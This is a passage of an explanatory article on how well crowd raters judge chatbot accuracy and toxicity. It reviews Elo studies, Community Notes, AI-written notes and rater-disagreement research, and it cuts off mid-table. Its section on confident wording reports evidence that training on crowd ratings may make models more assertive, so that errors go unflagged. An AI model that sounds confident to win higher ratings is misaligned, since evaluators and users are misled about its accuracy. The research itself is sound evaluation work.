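Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the comparisons. Each had at least a master's degree and had attended two tutorials on the task, which is far less training than a professional fact-checker has. GPT-4 and Claude-1 were the AI judges. The table gives the overall Elo scores for the long version of each answer, followed by the short version.

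| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| About three minor errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| About three major errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
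| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The crowd rated long answers with major factual errors slightly higher than long answers that were accurate but ungrammatical. Both AI judges did the same by a wider margin, and only the experts rated the inaccurate answers lower.

Crowd raters usually picked a winner, but their choice had little to do with the errors. They called a tie in only 9% of comparisons, against 20% for the experts, although Wu and Aji describe the crowd as indecisive because its scores stay so close to the starting value of 1000.

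#### Asking about accuracy alone

As a remedy, Wu and Aji propose three separate Elo scores, which they call the Multi-Elo Rating System. These are the accuracy scores, again with the long version first.

| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1056 / 963 | 1180 / 1040 | 1200 / 1158 |
| One minor factual error | 1026 / 978 | 1090 / 898 | 1120 / 1016 |
| About three minor errors | 1036 / 978 | 1044 / 931 | 993 / 857 |
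| About three major errors | 1030 / 955 | 963 / 787 | 794 / 746 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1028 / 979 | 1121 / 971 | 1139 / 1051 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 / 956 | 1076 / 898 | 1018 / 908 |

The crowd gave short, correct answers an Elo score of 963 and short answers with major errors a score of 955. These scores imply that the crowd would prefer the correct answer 51% of the time. The experts' scores of 1040 and 787 imply 81%, and GPT-4's scores imply 91%.

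Among long answers, the gap between the crowd's ratings of correct answers and of those with major errors was 66 points when raters judged answers overall and 26 points when they judged accuracy. The smaller gap on accuracy may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the narrower question made raters more careful.

An answer's length affected the crowd's accuracy scores more than its correctness did. Long and short correct answers should have tied on accuracy, but the crowd scored the long ones 93 points higher. GPT-4's gap was smaller, at 42 points. The experts' gap was 140 points, so their accuracy scores also reflected something besides accuracy.

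The experts' scores are rough, since 200 comparisons give each kind of answer only about 33 contests. The 253-point gap between correct and badly wrong short answers is too large to be noise, but a 40-point gap could easily be noise. The scores probably also understate how far apart the experts would have put the answers with more contests, because every score starts at 1000 and moves by at most 32 points per contest.

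#### Separate questions or one form

GPT-4 judged the three dimensions either with a separate prompt for each or with one prompt for all three. It judged accuracy better with separate prompts, scoring short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with a minor error at 1120. With one prompt, the order reversed, with short correct answers at 1146 and long answers with a minor error at 1221. The order of the language scores was the same either way. This fits the evidence that judging several qualities at once lets them influence one another.

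Asking the three questions separately helped GPT-4, but the human raters answered all three on one form. That can't account for most of their difficulty, though. Even with a single prompt, GPT-4 scored long correct answers 479 points above long answers with major errors, while the crowd scored them 26 points above.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the heading Wu and Aji gave their discussion of these results, "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" It shows what crowds do under these common conditions, but not what they could do under better ones. The form unlocked after 20 seconds, but most people need closer to a minute to read 200 words, so raters could submit it without reading both answers. They also had no source to consult.

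### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues found in their first experiment that factual errors had little weight in overall scores. Their second experiment was about tone. Five language models from 2023 answered prompts with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple enough for a child, or technical like an expert. The models also answered without any such instruction, which brought the total to 1,500 texts.

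Three separate groups of Prolific workers rated overall quality, flagged errors, and scored how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Flagged by the crowd | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
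| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowd reported factual errors in cautious texts at more than half the rate the researchers did, but in assertive texts at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. If the five styles were chatbots on a leaderboard, the crowd's ratings would put the assertive one first for accuracy and the cautious one last, even though the researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious one. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

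The researchers' percentages appear to be based on about 50 to 60 texts per style. If so, 12.5% and 24.6% would be roughly 6 and 14 faulty texts, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But in every style, the crowd reported far fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for the text that sounded most confident.

As in the first experiment, raters were told to look facts up, but they probably didn't do so often, because the pay covered little more than the time needed to read. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent under three minutes reading a prompt and two texts and checking each text for seven kinds of error.

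Training models on crowd ratings may make them more assertive. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, and developers use such scores to train models. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained on human feedback on its own fresh outputs, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Its training also differed in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

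### Headlines and single statements

Crowds have done far better with news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk with three professional fact-checkers. They used 207 articles drawn from a set supplied by Facebook, whose selection software favoured articles that were likely to be misleading, covered civic or health topics, or had been widely shared.

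Each layperson saw only the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half of the laypeople also saw the publisher's web domain. All of them answered seven questions related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. The fact-checkers researched every article online and had up to 30 minutes for each of the first 20.

The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of articles, and their accuracy scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average score of 22 laypeople who saw the publisher correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, can match fact-checkers.

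This comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it is, because an average of three people's scores contains less random error than one person's and is easier to correlate with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, that person's correlation with their average would be about 0.72. The crowd's correlation was slightly lower, so it did almost as well as a single professional.

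That is still a good result for people who did no research. A crowd of 26 who knew the publisher scored a true article higher than one that was false, misleading or undecidable 86% of the time, and about 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous. Individual laypeople often got headlines wrong, but averaging their ratings made the crowd accurate. Each rating took 36 seconds, and ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

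A likely reason this crowd succeeded and Wu and Aji's failed is that false headlines are easier to spot. Allen and colleagues describe most of their headlines as implausible, and showing the publisher improved the crowd's scores a little. A chatbot's true and false sentences have the same tone and appear under the same name. A headline also usually makes one claim, so the rater knows what to judge. The number of votes can't explain the difference, because averaging brings out a weak signal only if the individual judgements contain one, and 880 votes on each kind of answer in Wu and Aji's study barely revealed the errors.

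#### With a search engine and a required source

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had 200 Mechanical Turk workers judge 180 statements by American and Australian politicians, with ten workers per statement. The workers scored overall truthfulness from −2 to 2 and had to submit a web page that supported their verdict, using a built-in search engine that hid the fact-checkers' own sites. They then scored seven other qualities, including correctness, neutrality, precision and completeness.

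Of the 681 people who began, 52% gave up and 18% failed the quality checks. Those who finished spent an average of 85 seconds rating overall truthfulness, including the search.

Workers barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.02 and 0.08 for every quality. Even so, their average truthfulness score was higher for statements that professional fact-checkers had rated closer to true. This is possible because averaging reduces random error. If two workers' scores correlate at 0.02 to 0.08, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.17 to 0.47. That is enough to show a trend across 180 statements but far too little to determine whether any one of them is true.

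The workers also tended to agree with statements, including false ones. A ranking of models can still be correct if this bias applies equally to all of them, but any estimate of how often a model is wrong will be skewed.

The seven extra scores are harder to trust. Their recorded times run from 3 to 9.4 seconds and rise by about a second with each question down the form, which suggests that the times were cumulative and that workers spent about one second on each question. Soprano and colleagues argue that the qualities are independent, citing only moderate correlations between some of them. But careless clicking would also lower the correlations, and there were no expert ratings of the separate qualities to check the workers' scores against.

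The study had no group without the search engine, so it can't show how much the tool helped. The researchers noticed no difference in quality between this study and an earlier one in which a crowd gave each of the same statements a single truthfulness score.

### Community Notes: agreement between opponents

The largest working crowd fact-checking system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note if enough people "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

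An early version simply required 84% of the ratings to be favourable, according to Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by the Twitter team that designed its replacement. A group of like-minded users could meet that bar by voting together. On 28 February 2022, by the dating in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), Twitter switched to a formula that predicts each rating from four terms:

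predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Leniency is the opposite of rater severity. The algorithm chooses the viewpoint numbers that best explain who has agreed with whom, without any input about anyone's politics, and in practice they line up closely with left and right. A note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms can't explain.

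Suppose the average is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and raters have viewpoints of either 1 or −1. Nine people on one side call note A helpful, and one person on the other side calls it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly:

same side: 0.2 + 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1

other side: 0.2 + 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = 0

Five people from each side call note B helpful, which gives it a viewpoint score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 0.8. X requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, so note B passes and note A fails despite its 90% approval.

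#### Many good notes never appear

The real algorithm also pulls helpfulness towards zero when a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that this amounts to adding about nine imaginary ratings with a helpfulness of zero. With ten ratings, Note B's 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 10/19, or 0.42, which is just enough for the note to be shown. With eight ratings it would have 0.38 and stay hidden. A note that averaged 0.5 would need 36 ratings to be shown.

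This caution reduces coverage. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes 6%. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that group, 69% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

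Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. Among other safeguards, the rule checks that one more hostile rating would not reverse the decision. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule added 35,945 to the 91,670 that X had published. Raters whom X had picked at random found 85.8% of the additions helpful, compared with 86.5% of the notes that only X's system published. The rule also made it harder for hostile accounts to suppress notes but easier to promote them. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, while five accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

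#### Whether published notes are true

These figures all measure helpfulness, not accuracy. The best-known check on accuracy, cited by Laprevotte, is by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. Medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages, says only that helpful notes tend to be accurate "in some domains", and adds that the algorithm does nothing about misleading posts that nobody annotates.

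The formula protects only against shared errors that follow political lines. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single viewpoint number per person to avoid overfitting. The system can therefore reward only agreement between left and right. If both sides believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, a note repeating the myth could get a high helpfulness score. Most chatbot errors, such as a wrong date or an invented citation, have no political side, so the method would offer little protection against them beyond its correction for lenient raters.

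### Rewarding raters for being right

Hosking et al., Allen et al., and Soprano et al. all paid raters a fixed amount, although paying for correct verdicts seems an obvious way to get them to check facts. Allen et al. did so deliberately, because their crowd was meant to answer complaints that fact-checkers are biased, and it couldn't have done that if raters had been paid for agreeing with fact-checkers.

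Rewarding raters requires a standard of correctness, and the easiest one to obtain is the crowd's own verdict. Community Notes adopted this standard in September 2022, when it began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched a note's final status. Contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after this change in *Auditing the Auditors*.

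Raters in the platform's political minority moved towards the majority. Their share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the average distance of their viewpoints from the centre fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between political alignment and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts.

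Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these numbers as strategic conformity, noting that veteran raters shifted more than newcomers did. A more favorable reading could also be that raters put partisanship aside. The study compares periods before and after October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, so the shift may have other causes. When raters guess what others will say, they no longer provide independent evidence, and their agreement becomes a worse guide to the truth.

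A leaderboard could avoid this by mixing in answers that professionals have already checked and paying raters a bonus only for those. They wouldn't know which answers carried the bonus, so they would have a reason to check every answer.

### AI fact-checkers with search

Since July 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write Community Notes, which people still rate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a report by the publication Indicator that eight AI bots now write half of all notes.

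Li and Bakker ran one such system from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). Their program searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and wrote one if there was. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare the program's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 notes that people had written about the same posts.

Raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Raters more often credited the AI notes with neutral language and better sources. The advantage was largest on subjects such as health and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources exist, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

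X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

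Like every crowd rating of accuracy, these results may reflect how the notes were written as well as whether they were correct. Good corrections use neutral, well-sourced prose, which is also what language models produce most easily. Hosking and colleagues' experiment is a reason to open the links and check the claims before concluding that the AI notes were more accurate.

AI search could still help crowd raters by finding relevant pages. Trained raters who had the source article agreed more on the accuracy of summaries than on any other quality, and a search tool could similarly give people rating chatbots sources to check against. But a search tool built on the model being rated may overlook that model's mistakes.

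### The cost of checking, and the problem of rare errors

Crowd raters do best with single claims, so researchers could split each chatbot answer into separate claims, but this gets expensive. Soprano and colleagues paid $2 for 11 statements. At that rate, ten verdicts on one claim would cost about $1.80 before fees, an answer with six claims about $11, and 1,000 such answers from one model about $11,000. Checking single claims also won't catch answers that mislead by leaving something out.

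Judging accuracy gets harder as models improve. The wrong answers in Wu and Aji's study contained up to three errors in 100 words, some of them absurd. Current models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a crowd flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will flag 12 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so about four in five flags will be false alarms.

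If another model gets only 1% of its answers wrong, the crowd will flag 5.55% of its answers, compared with 6.1% of the first model's. Researchers would need about 28,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With perfect checkers, they would need about 2,300. If requiring a source for every flag cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, about 8,300 answers per model would be enough, even if the crowd caught no more errors.

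## Can a crowd judge toxicity?

Toxicity is hard for a crowd to rate for two reasons. Chatbots rarely give toxic answers in ordinary use, so false alarms can outnumber real cases even when every rater is careful. People also disagree about what is toxic, and they can't look up the answer. Using prompts that are more likely to produce toxic answers largely solves the problem of rarity, but it does nothing to resolve the disagreement.

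### When almost nothing is toxic

Suppose 5 of 1,000 chatbot answers are toxic, and a rater catches 90% of the toxic answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, the rater flags 4.5 toxic answers and 19.9 harmless ones. About 18% of the flags are right, although the rater judges 98% of all the answers correctly.

A majority vote of three such raters does much better if their errors are independent. The chances that at least two of them flag an answer are:

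toxic answer: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

harmless answer: 0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.0012

The majority will flag about 4.9 toxic answers and 1.2 harmless ones, so about 80% of its flags are right. Nearly all the improvement comes from discarding false alarms that only one person raised.

This gain shrinks when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose every rater flags ten of the harmless answers because they contain something like a slur quoted in a history lesson, and each rater flags 1% of the other harmless answers by accident. Each person still flags about 2% of the harmless answers. The majority vote removes almost all the accidental flags but keeps the ten shared mistakes, so only 32% of the answers it flags are toxic. Adding more raters can't raise that above a third, because even a vote that catches all five toxic answers also flags the ten harmless ones.

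Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that some raters marked a chatbot's harmless reply as unsafe because the user had said something harmful.

Because toxic answers are rare, differences between models are also hard to detect, as with factual errors. With raters like the one above, researchers would need about 21,000 answers from each model to reliably detect that one gives toxic answers twice as often as the other. In pairwise comparisons, rarity leads to ties, which may partly explain the 65% tie rate that Petrova and colleagues reported for trust, ethics and safety.

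Researchers therefore need prompts that provoke toxic answers. If 200 of 1,000 answers are toxic, the rater in the first example will flag 180 of them and 16 non-toxic answers, so 92% of the flags will be right.

The resulting rates do not describe everyday use. A model that gives toxic answers to 20% of hostile prompts might do so in one in a thousand ordinary conversations or one in a million, depending on how often users are hostile. The ranking of models could also change, since a model that turns toxic when users keep provoking it may be polite to everyone else. Estimating the everyday rate requires a large random sample of real conversations. Researchers could have one person rate each conversation and send only the flagged ones, about 24 per 1,000 in the first example, to several more raters. This would remove accidental flags with few extra ratings, but not mistakes that raters share.

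### Who the raters are, and what they believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly toxicity ratings vary with raters' identities and beliefs. In the first study, 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five contained swearwords but no slurs, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The workers then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes.

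Workers' beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts well. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation between people. Racism ratings also correlated with believing that hate speech does harm (0.53), believing that offensive speech should be free (−0.47) and being conservative (−0.44).

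Race mattered less. Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White workers rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. But only 13% of the workers were Black, so the study could have missed modest differences.

The second study was more like ordinary crowd rating: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again saw less racism in anti-Black posts. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than other raters did. The same crowd can therefore miss some hateful text and also flag harmless text because of its dialect.

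Raters' group identity can still affect their ratings. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a Google study, recruited separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters and found statistically significant differences in their ratings of online comments. But demographic labels predict any one person's ratings only roughly. When Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tried to predict individual ratings in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, demographics guessed from people's survey answers worked about as well as the true ones, which suggests that demographics add little to what the survey answers already reveal.

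Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar conclusion from four collections of harmful-language ratings, including Kennedy and colleagues'. They used a statistical model with a separate baseline for each rater and each text, then looked for characteristics that still helped predict the ratings. In the two collections they analysed in full, no rater characteristic did so by itself.

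Combinations of characteristics did help. In one collection, the number of hateful words in a comment raised older people's scores more than younger people's. In the Kennedy data, older people gave lower hate speech ratings than younger people among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. A study that compared only age groups could have missed both effects, because they partly cancel out. The method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so its results don't rule out weak demographic differences.

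A panel that matches the population by age, sex and race can still produce a skewed toxicity score if its members' beliefs are unusual. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers collect and report raters' attitudes as well as their demographics. In their second study, they measured each attitude with a single question.

### One hundred raters and a safety expert

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations, each rated by many people, that shows how much raters disagree. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns. The researchers selected 350 of these conversations for a detailed study so that about half were unsafe. That proportion therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbot was unsafe in normal use.

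The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race or ethnicity. Each person rated the last reply in all 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 people called a reply safe 61% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

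"Unsafe" is a broader category here than "toxic". Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company policy, and one yes was enough to label the reply unsafe. A reply could therefore get this label for recommending a brand as well as for insulting somebody.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the crowd's majority verdicts with labels that Google's trust-and-safety experts gave the same conversations. These experts write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert chose each label and a pool of five checked it.

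| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd majority agreed on 66% of conversations. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was 0.32. When Wang and colleagues compared the experts with individual crowd raters, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.20. The crowd majority identified just 40% of the replies that the experts considered unsafe, far below the 90% in the earlier example, although these conversations were harder to judge than most.

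Part of the gap comes from rules the crowd was unlikely to know. Agreement between crowd and experts was 0.31 on harmful content and 0.24 on unfair bias, but 0.13 on company policy. In one conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July offered to set off fireworks for the chatbot, which said it liked the sound of a Catherine wheel. The experts marked this as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, though few people would call the reply toxic.

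Other disagreements were about toxicity itself. A user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to answer and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts marked the reply unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. In general, the experts cited bias over inherited traits about twice as often as the crowd did, and bias over gender or sexuality about four times as often.

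Agreement was lowest, at 0.08, for conversations about gender and sexism. The crowd's ratings varied relatively little across these conversations, so the raters seem to have applied a steady standard that differed from the experts', and confusion probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues argue that the two groups have different expertise, since the experts know the company's policies and the crowd raters know what has hurt or offended them. That is a fair reason not to count every disagreement with the experts as an error, but it doesn't make the crowd right about the "scrawny" reply, because most of the raters were not among the people the question mocked.

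Agreement with the experts was between 0.16 and 0.23 for every demographic group, so no group came much closer than the others. But groups could differ sharply on a single conversation. When a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", the chatbot answered, "Great! I will be here when you return!" The experts rated the reply unsafe, as did 44% of White raters, 59% of Asian raters, 70% of Latino raters and 71% of Black raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how much groups usually differ. There were also only 25 White raters, which puts the margin of error on their figure at about 19 percentage points.

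#### Three reasons for disagreeing

Oesterling and colleagues looked for the reasons behind these disagreements without asking the raters to explain their ratings. They used a language model to tag each conversation with features from a long list, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicted the ratings, and compared those rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

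Some raters had misunderstood the task. For example, some judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's. Others had interpreted the instructions differently from the experts where these were incomplete. They considered a reply unsafe if it followed a hateful remark by changing the subject without objecting, for example, or by asking a friendly question. Oesterling and colleagues also found differences that they attribute to values. When a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older raters to find the reply unsafe.

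Training can correct a misreading and clearer instructions can fill a gap, but neither should be used to change people's values. In practice, these sources of disagreement overlap. Deciding whether a chatbot must object to a hateful remark clarifies the instructions, but it also takes a side in a disagreement about values. The fitted rules are also only guesses at people's reasons, since several sets of rules may fit 350 ratings about equally well.

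### A different scale, or a different view of harm

Graded ratings add another ambiguity. A rater who gives an abusive answer 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, when most people give it 4, may avoid the top of the scale or may find the answer less harmful. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of responsiveness to help distinguish these cases. Both need reference labels that mark each output as harmful or harmless, which can come from experts or from the rest of the crowd.

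The first measure checks ordering. For each score a rater uses, one calculates the share of outputs with that score that the reference calls harmful. The share should rise with the score. The gain at score s is:

the sum, over every lower score i, of (share at s − highest share at any score from 0 to i)

Adding up the gains and dividing by the largest possible total gives a number from 0 to 1, with negative totals counted as 0. The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as failures.

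The table shows both measures for four invented raters. Each scored 100 outputs from 0 to 2, and 20 of the outputs are harmful according to the reference.

| Rater | Harmful outputs scored 0, 1 and 2 | Harmless outputs scored 0, 1 and 2 | Ordering | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 0, 5, 15 | 60, 20, 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Avoids high scores | 10, 5, 5 | 75, 5, 0 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
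| Notices harm but grades it at random | 0, 10, 10 | 70, 5, 5 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Sees harm in other places | 12, 4, 4 | 48, 16, 16 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

For the rater who avoids high scores, the harmful share rises from 12% at score 0 to 50% at score 1 and 100% at score 2. The gains of 0.38 and 1.38 add up to 1.76 out of a possible 2 on this scale, so ordering is 0.88. A high score from this rater is still strong evidence of harm, but discrimination is low because half of the harmful outputs got a 0, the same score as most harmless ones. The last rater's harmful share is 20% at every score, so those scores contain no information about harm as defined by the reference labels.

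Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 30 raters and 1,000 items. Shifting scores downwards reduced discrimination much more than ordering, while grading severe items at random mainly reduced ordering. Standard rank correlations followed discrimination and were largely insensitive to the random grading of severe items. The many-facet Rasch model would describe the reluctant rater as severe, but it assumes that everyone measures harm on one scale, so it treats a different view of harm as misfit.

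A low result on both measures suggests that a rater perceives harm differently, but it can also mean that the rater misunderstood the scale or that the reference is unreliable. The only way to tell is to read the disputed items.

A group's scores depend heavily on the reference used. Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images by groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. With experts as the reference, the Latino and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering but normal discrimination. With the rest of the crowd as the reference, the Black groups came last on both. Black raters therefore diverged from the rest of the crowd but not from the experts, perhaps because the experts' guidelines covered harms that other crowd members overlooked.

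The researchers also tested the measures on the social media comments that Pandita and colleagues had used. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that 17,280 people rated those comments. The only reference for judging these ratings was the rest of the crowd. Groups of religious raters and groups of LGBTQ raters scored lower on ordering, while raters aged 18 to 24 did best overall. A company that kept only the most "responsive" raters by this standard would tend to lose people who see harms that the majority misses. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups. Neither collection contained chatbot answers, so the results for particular groups may not carry over to a chatbot leaderboard.

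Raters can agree on which kinds of harm are worse and still disagree about whether a particular response is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters' median harm scores for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. When they had to call each model response either harmful or safe, their agreement beyond chance was low (average kappa 0.31), and they disputed 143 of 525 cases.

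### Noise to remove, or information to report?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each output has a correct label and that raters see it imperfectly. If so, averaging or voting brings the score closer to the truth. This is plainly right for some of the disagreement, since people click carelessly and some rate the wrong half of the conversation. Preserving all of these errors to reflect the diversity of raters would make the score less useful.

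In practice, a company also needs one threshold even if its users will never agree on one, because a filter must either block an answer or let it through. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a technology company's choice between two filters for controversial questions. On 7,795 test questions, the filters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.09). The stricter one blocked 988 questions that the other allowed, while the reverse happened only 23 times.

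The researchers asked 80 people about 50 of the disputed questions. Participants often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but their average answers leaned clearly towards "yes", and the researchers recommended the stricter filter. A crowd that disagrees can therefore still support a single decision. However, the evidence for this decision is weak, because participants judged whether a question called for a subjective or value-based answer, not whether they wanted the company to block it.

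The opposing view is that people's reactions are part of what a toxicity score should measure. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys this approach, known as perspectivism, and lists many datasets that keep every person's rating along with details such as religion, politics or disability. Knowing about the raters helps to predict their disagreement, which it would not do if the disagreement were only noise. The correlations that Sap and colleagues found are far from zero, and *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) reports better toxicity predictions from a model that considers the rater's group and the group a comment targets.

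Forcing people to agree can also make a measure worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers classifying television programmes by violence worked hard to get high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The ratings were reliable, but few viewers would have called them a measure of violence.

Maurer and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right. They split the 4,309 raters in one dataset into two random halves with similar characteristics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the patterns linking ratings to raters and texts appeared in both halves. Those patterns are good evidence of real differences between people, but many of the others may be due to chance in who was sampled. Anyone basing a policy on a gap between groups should therefore first check that it appears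 in a second sample.

A rating system can use disagreement as information without letting a single objection decide the result. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the system flags anything that at least one group would consider harmful. This protects people whom a vote would ignore, but it can only add flags. In the opening example, if an objection from any one of the three raters were enough, the system would flag all five toxic answers and about 59 harmless ones, so only 8% of flags would be right. Requiring objections from a substantial share of a group would prevent most accidental flags.

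Not all raters' opinions about toxicity are equally relevant. If people with racist beliefs see nothing wrong with an anti-Black joke, their ratings show how they would react to it, but not how it affects Black readers. Researchers have to decide whose reactions the score should measure, and if they average everyone's ratings, they make that decision without stating it.

An invented example shows what different summaries of toxicity ratings keep. One hundred people, 20 of them from a minority group, rate two chatbot answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as an objection. The first answer is brusque, and everyone gives it a 2. The second contains a veiled insult to the minority group. Eighteen members of the group and seven other people give it a 5, and everyone else gives it a 1.

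| Summary | Brusque answer | Veiled insult |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.0 | 2.0 |
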